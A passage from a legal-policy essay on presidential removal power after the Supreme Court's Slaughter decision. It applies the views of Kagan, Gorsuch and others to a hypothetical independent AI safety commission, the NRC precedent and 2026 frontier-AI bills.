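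Kagan also thought Presidents should stay out of adjudication, where an agency applies the law to particular parties who are entitled to an impartial decision. She was more cautious about letting them direct scientific findings than policy. Scientists should determine how much of a chemical causes cancer, but how much risk the public should accept is partly a value judgment, and experts have no special authority over it. Science and policy are often hard to separate because scientists have to make judgments when the evidence is incomplete. A President who dislikes a rule also has a reason to dispute the science behind it.

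### Does presidential control make agencies accountable?

Critics have mostly challenged the accountability claim. A presidential election is a single vote on hundreds of issues, so it is weak evidence of what the public thinks of a particular safety rule. A second-term President will not face the voters again. Before Kagan wrote, Farina had argued that no single institution, including the presidency, can supply the consent of the governed for everything agencies do.

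Another problem is that regulatory review mostly happens out of sight. The public knew whom to credit or blame when Clinton announced a rule from the White House, but a President can also claim the popular rules and leave agencies to take the blame for the rest. Kagan's argument is therefore much stronger when Presidents take public responsibility for rules than when they pressure agencies in private, and nothing about presidential control guarantees that they will act in public.

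In *Presidential Administration and the Traditions of Administrative Law*, Merrill (2015) asked what would limit presidential administration in areas that courts do not review. He feared that if the only check is a process run inside the executive branch, administrative law could rationalize "the exercise of raw power" when it should prevent abuse.

Accountability was also central to *Slaughter*. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) described the old commissions as outside the ordinary chain of presidential accountability. Justice Sotomayor thought they were only partly outside it, because presidents often choose the chair and can influence policy through the budget, and the FTC's priorities had plainly shifted between administrations. She drew on Kagan's dissent in *Seila Law*, which listed many features besides removal that affect how responsive an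 agency is to the President. Kagan's 2001 article is also good evidence that presidents can influence agencies without firing anyone, through review, directives and public announcements. But these tools worked mainly on executive agencies, whose heads knew that the President could fire them.

### Two citations in Slaughter

Chief Justice Roberts quoted a footnote from Kagan's article in which she wrote that insulating agencies from the President "will tend to enhance Congress's own authority over the insulated activities." He used it to answer the argument that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. In his view, independence had only moved power from the President to Congress, not taken these agencies out of politics.

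The quotation supports that claim. Members of Congress control agency budgets and can call commissioners to hearings, so a commissioner who does not fear the President may pay more attention to them. But Kagan was describing a political effect, which is not necessarily unconstitutional, since Congress gains influence over agencies in many lawful ways. To reach his conclusion from her observation, Roberts also needed his reading of Article II, which Kagan had rejected in *Seila Law* before joining the dissent in *Slaughter*.

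He used Strauss's work in a similar way, quoting a 1984 article by Strauss to criticize the "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" labels of *Humphrey's Executor*. Strauss's criticism of the labels is persuasive, but someone can accept it and still think Congress may protect commissioners from removal for other reasons.

In a concurrence that no other Justice joined, Justice Gorsuch wrote that the idea of technical experts neutrally charting the nation's course soon came to look "quaint", a word he borrowed from Kagan. His example was William Humphrey, a former congressman who joined the FTC after losing a Senate race. Humphrey had close ties to northwestern timber interests that the FTC had investigated, and Gorsuch thought party loyalty had done more than expertise to get him the job.

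This is a fair criticism of the early case for independent agencies, whose supporters promised a science of administration, but it applies less to the modern case. Sotomayor defended independence partly on grounds of expertise, but also because it provides continuity and makes it harder for a President to use an agency against his enemies. The last two reasons do not require commissioners to be neutral scientists, and a commission with members from both parties is designed on the assumption that they will have political views. Gorsuch based the constitutional point on *Myers* and Madison's argument for a chain of command, not on Kagan.

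Kagan's position seems consistent over 25 years. In 2001 she thought presidential control was usually good policy but that Congress could choose otherwise. In 2025, dissenting from an emergency order in *Trump v. Wilcox*, she wrote that Congress had given these agencies power "precisely because" the White House did not fully control them. Someone who liked her policy argument for presidential control could still reasonably side with Congress in *Slaughter*.

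### Who now holds the delegated powers

Gorsuch made better use of the *Wilcox* dissent. He asked what should happen now that the agencies are no longer independent, if Congress gave them so much power because they were. He agreed that the President must be able to remove the commissioners, but pointed out that Congress had also given them powers he considered legislative and judicial. After the Court's decision, he wrote, all the powers of the so-called fourth branch still exist and "have just been reassigned to the President."

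Gorsuch was especially concerned about agencies' powers being used in combination. A company that has angered the White House might survive an FCC investigation, but not if it also faced an FTC rule against its business practices and a prosecution for a new offense created by the Securities and Exchange Commission. He also mentioned that in 2025, after a television host's remarks, the FCC's chairman had suggested there would be more work for the agency if broadcasters did not act.

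Presidents had begun to take more control before the ruling. Earlier orders had exempted independent agencies' rules from OIRA review, but Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed in February 2025, extended review to many of them. The order did not cover the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. It also required executive branch employees to follow the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law. The order thus extends the first of Kagan's tools to agencies that her own presumption would have excluded. A commissioner who ignored the order had some protection before *Slaughter*, but the President can now dismiss her. Gorsuch also noted that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands more positions into a category with weaker civil service protection, which extends presidential influence below the level of agency heads.

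Like Gorsuch, Lessig and Sunstein started from the fact that agencies make broad policy under vague statutes. They took this delegation as given and asked who should supervise it, which led them toward the President. Gorsuch thinks much of the delegation is unconstitutional. He wants courts to enforce limits on how much lawmaking power Congress can give away, demand clear authorization for extraordinary regulatory powers, and send more disputes to independent judges and juries.

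They disagree partly about which danger is worse. Lessig and Sunstein worried about policymakers whom voters cannot hold accountable. Gorsuch accepts that worry but adds that an elected official can also have too much power, and he quotes Madison's warning in *Federalist* No. 47 against accumulating all powers in the same hands. Sunstein (2025) has since divided the separation of powers into six prohibitions, including one against the executive exercising legislative power and another against it exercising judicial power. In these terms, the Court in *Slaughter* enforced the President's claim to executive power but left open whether some of what he now controls belongs to Congress or the courts.

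Gorsuch's warning is persuasive even to people who reject his remedy. Sotomayor quoted his reference to "real risks" and shared his doubt that Congress could easily undo the change. Congress may have delegated a power by simple majority, but a President who wants to keep it can veto the bill that takes it back, and overriding the veto requires two-thirds of both houses. His remedy, a strict limit on delegation, is more doubtful. The Court has seldom enforced such a limit, and doing so could disable agencies that Congress still wants.

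## How each argument applies to a federal AI regulator

The main scholarly works on the removal power do not discuss AI, and much of the commentary on the AI bills of 2026 is about testing, deadlines and staffing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on one of those bills, comes fairly close to the subject because it discusses who would appoint the official in charge, but it is mainly about whether the new office could do its job. This section therefore applies the scholars' arguments to a case they did not consider.

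Suppose Congress created a five-member AI commission modeled on the FTC, with staggered terms, a limit on how many members could belong to one party, and protection from removal without cause. The commission would test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), write binding safety rules, approve each model before release, fine developers who broke the rules, and sue them in federal court.

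### Which powers count as executive

The rules, fines and lawsuits are easy to classify because they match the three FTC functions that Chief Justice Roberts called executive. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling probably ends for-cause protection at any commission with powers like these.

Release approval is almost certainly an executive power, though the question is a little harder because Roberts did not discuss licensing. The process arguably resembles a court's work, since a company applies, the commission hears evidence, and the members apply a legal standard, but Roberts treated the FTC's in-house adjudication as executive too. The Supreme Court also described executive power broadly enough to cover any agency that carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties," and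 a commission that refuses approval stops a company from releasing its product.

Congress could instead require the regulator to get a federal judge's order before blocking a release. The judge would be independent of the President, but the regulator would still choose whether to seek an order, and the Supreme Court regards that choice as executive.

### Separating testing from enforcement

Testing has the best chance of keeping its independence if Congress separates it from the regulator's other powers. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, provided it does not "foist those agencies upon the President." A body that tested models and reported to Congress might qualify. But the legal support is thin, because the Court took its remark about agencies that investigate and inform from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976),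 which was about who could appoint members of the Federal Election Commission.

Much would depend on the legal effect of the test results. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing office. Congress had told him to report which spending cuts would meet a deficit target and required the President to make those cuts. The Court struck this down because the report amounted to executing the law, which an officer removable by Congress may not do. An AI testing body would have a related problem if no developer could release a model without its favorable report, because the testers would in effect be approving releases.

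Testers also need access to the models, which a company might refuse. If the testers could fine the company for refusing, they would be enforcing a law against a private party. Congress could instead subpoena companies itself, or rely on a regulator that the President controls to order them to cooperate. But a President who disliked the testers could tell that regulator not to issue the orders.

Independent testers would therefore have little power to stop anything themselves. Reviewers in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considered a similar problem when they commented on a proposal for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test models before release without the power to block them. They thought a developer's other obligations would carry consequences because of legal liability for severe harms.

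Liability is a good answer to the removal problem because injured people can bring their own lawsuits and the President cannot order them to stop. An independent test report would be useful evidence in these lawsuits. But most of them come after the harm, which is a serious weakness if the harm is a catastrophe.

To claim the Federal Reserve exception, the whole commission would need a historical precedent comparable to the First and Second Banks, and there is no obvious candidate. The closest early example may be an 1838 law under which federal district judges, not the President, appointed inspectors to do technical safety tests on steamboat hulls and boilers. However, the law came 22 years after the Second Bank's charter, and the inspectors were local officials, not heads of an agency. Arguing that AI matters as much as monetary policy would not help much without such a precedent.

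### Firing a commissioner who refuses approval

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help attackers shut down power grids. A commissioner votes against allowing its release. The President thinks the delay will help foreign competitors, so he fires her without alleging inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. If she sued over the firing, she would almost certainly lose under *Slaughter*, however good her reasons for the vote were.

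Bamzai and Prakash's argument leads to the same result. Approving models under a statute is carrying out the law, so the President may remove the person who does it. Her expertise makes no difference, because their argument is about who holds the power, not who would use it best. But the firing would not make the release lawful. Her replacement would still have to apply the standard in the statute, and a court might set aside an approval that ignored the tests.

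Shugerman's and Chabot's arguments support the opposite conclusion, and they also depend little on expertise. If the founding-era record does not establish an unlimited removal power, Congress can protect a commissioner whether she is a scientist or a former politician. Under Shugerman's reading of the Take Care Clause, the President's motive might matter. A President who fired her to enrich a friend's company would be violating a duty of faithful execution, while one who honestly disagreed with her about the risk might not be.

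The President could replace three of the five members of the Sinking Fund Commission. Chabot's evidence therefore supports an AI commission with a protected minority more strongly than one with five protected members.

For Lessig and Sunstein, whether the President should control the approval of frontier models depends on whether approval is more like making broad policy or deciding an individual claim. It has features of both, since each decision concerns one company's model but could set policy for much of the industry, in which the Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier labs. Expertise matters here if political pressure would make the decision worse, as it might with interest rates. On balance, their reasoning probably supports presidential control over general safety standards but leaves the decision on a single application to the commissioner.

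Kagan holds that Congress may protect the commissioner from removal if it chooses. Expertise matters more in her account of who should direct the decision, because she distinguishes scientific findings from judgments about acceptable risk. If the model succeeded in three of twenty simulated attacks on a power grid, the commissioner could use her training to judge whether the simulation was realistic, but not to decide whether that success rate was acceptable.

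Under Kagan's presumption about statutes, the President could fire every commissioner who voted no and still be unable to approve the model himself.

### The nuclear comparison

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the closest technical comparison. Congress created it in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The NRC has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. It licenses reactors, writes safety rules and fines operators. The statute limits removal to the same three grounds as the FTC's, but that limit is probably unconstitutional under the reasoning of *Slaughter*. President Trump had already fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in June 2025 without stating a cause.

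The history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives some support to the argument for more presidential control. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found serious management problems at the NRC and recommended replacing its five members with a single administrator who would serve at the President's pleasure. President Carter kept the five-member structure but gave the chairman more authority, especially in emergencies. So the worry that nobody is clearly in charge of an independent agency has a practical basis in safety regulation. It may be a bigger worry for AI, since a decision about one model can affect defense, trade and cybersecurity at once, and a commission has no authority to coordinate the departments responsible for them.

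But presidential control can also extend to technical questions. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for deciding applications for new reactors. He also told it to reconsider its reliance on a model in which any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk. The evidence on very small doses is uncertain, so using that model is partly a choice about how cautious to be, and an elected President has a fair claim to make that choice. But Trump also wanted more reactors, which gave him a reason to prefer one answer to the scientific question. A President who wants faster AI development would have the same kind of reason to doubt a test whose results would slow it down.

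The continuity argument is weaker for AI commissioners than for nuclear ones. Reactors run for decades, while developers replace AI models within months. A commissioner appointed for technical knowledge could be out of date well before a long term ended. Continuity probably matters more among the staff who run the tests and remember how earlier models behaved.

Protection from favoritism is the strongest reason for independence. A President may have friends or enemies among the few frontier developers, and an approval could be worth billions of dollars. The executive branch can also act quickly. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models that month. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. By the end of the month, the Commerce Department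 had withdrawn the controls but reserved the right to reconsider.

The Center for American Progress argued that the controls, which forced the models out of public access, had turned a voluntary framework into "de facto licensing." The episode shows that officials could block public access to a major product and restore it within weeks without persuading an independent commissioner, though it is not evidence of favoritism.

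These considerations support insulating test findings and decisions about individual companies. They give much less support to insulating the choice of how much risk the public should bear. Elected officials should make that choice openly.

### The bills before Congress

None of the three main AI bills of December 2026 relies on an independent commission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

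| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Commerce Secretary can block dangerous models |

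*Slaughter* changes little for these bills, because the President could already fire the Commerce Secretary at will. A President who wanted a model released could tell the Secretary not to block it. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so the bills risk recreating the conflict between promotion and regulation that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have put mandatory testing in the Energy Department instead (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

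Choosing between private and government testers involves a tradeoff. The President cannot fire the staff of a private verification organization, but the government can still pressure it through licensing. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee these organizations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Private testers may also depend on the industry for work. Government evaluators do not, but they work for a department that the President controls.

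The SAFE AI Act would give the executive branch the most power. Hashim and colleagues reported that it would let CAISI require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require human oversight of AI research. Those powers might prevent a disaster, but Gorsuch's warning about powers passing to the President applies especially to them. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

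All three bills leave stronger state laws in place, although the FRONTIER Act's earlier July version would have stopped states from passing some new AI laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). State laws offer a kind of independence that *Slaughter* does not affect, because the President cannot fire state regulators.

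### What Congress can still do

Congress could still make the regulator a commission and use voting rules to replace some of the lost protection. The Congressional Research Service suggested quorum rules, which set how many members must be present, and supermajority rules, which could require a vote from the minority party.

The effect of a supermajority rule depends on how it counts votes. If it requires four-fifths of the members then in office, the President can fire opponents until the remaining members meet the threshold. If it requires four votes on a five-seat commission, firing a dissenter does not add a vote, so the President would need a replacement, whom the Senate could refuse to confirm. A limit on how many members may belong to one party would strengthen this check if courts continued to allow such limits.

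The effect of a deadlock also depends on the statute. A commission without a quorum would stop releases if developers need its approval, as under the MONITOR Act, but models could be released if the commission has to act to block them. Congress would have to decide which mistake it feared more, and might want a separate emergency procedure.

Mandatory procedures are less likely to paralyze the agency. Congress could require the regulator to publish the testers' findings before each decision, with dangerous details removed, and to explain any departure from them. The President could still get his way, but voters and courts would see that he had overruled the findings. This would partly answer critics of Kagan's accountability argument, who object that presidential influence often happens in private.

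The NRC has a similar safeguard in its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose experts review license applications and report publicly. In a 2025 order, the President told the NRC to reduce the committee to the minimum the statute required. If Congress wants strong outside review of AI models, it should therefore write the reviewers' important duties into the law.

Senate confirmation is another option. The July FRONTIER Act let the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary alone, although *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. Confirmation would give senators some influence over who is chosen, but it would not protect that person from removal.

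Congress could also delegate less, for instance by specifying in the statute which test results bar a release. That leaves less room for favoritism, but a rule about a fast-changing technology can become outdated. The July bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and let the Under Secretary raise that threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with fewer operations could have escaped the rules.

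Removal protection for technical staff could be especially valuable, but its legal status is unsettled. Before *Slaughter*, as the Congressional Research Service explained, the Court recognized an exception for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A tester who runs evaluations and reports the results fits that description much better than an Under Secretary who writes rules. *Slaughter* may even help, because the Court objected in *Free Enterprise Fund* to two layers of protection, and a protected tester under a boss whom the President can fire has only one. But if the Court extends its chain-of-command reasoning to lower-ranking staff, it could strike down that layer too.

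Congress can make the staff more capable without waiting for the removal debate to be resolved. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for 2027–2029 and allowed higher pay for technical experts, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The July bill included neither provision for its new office.
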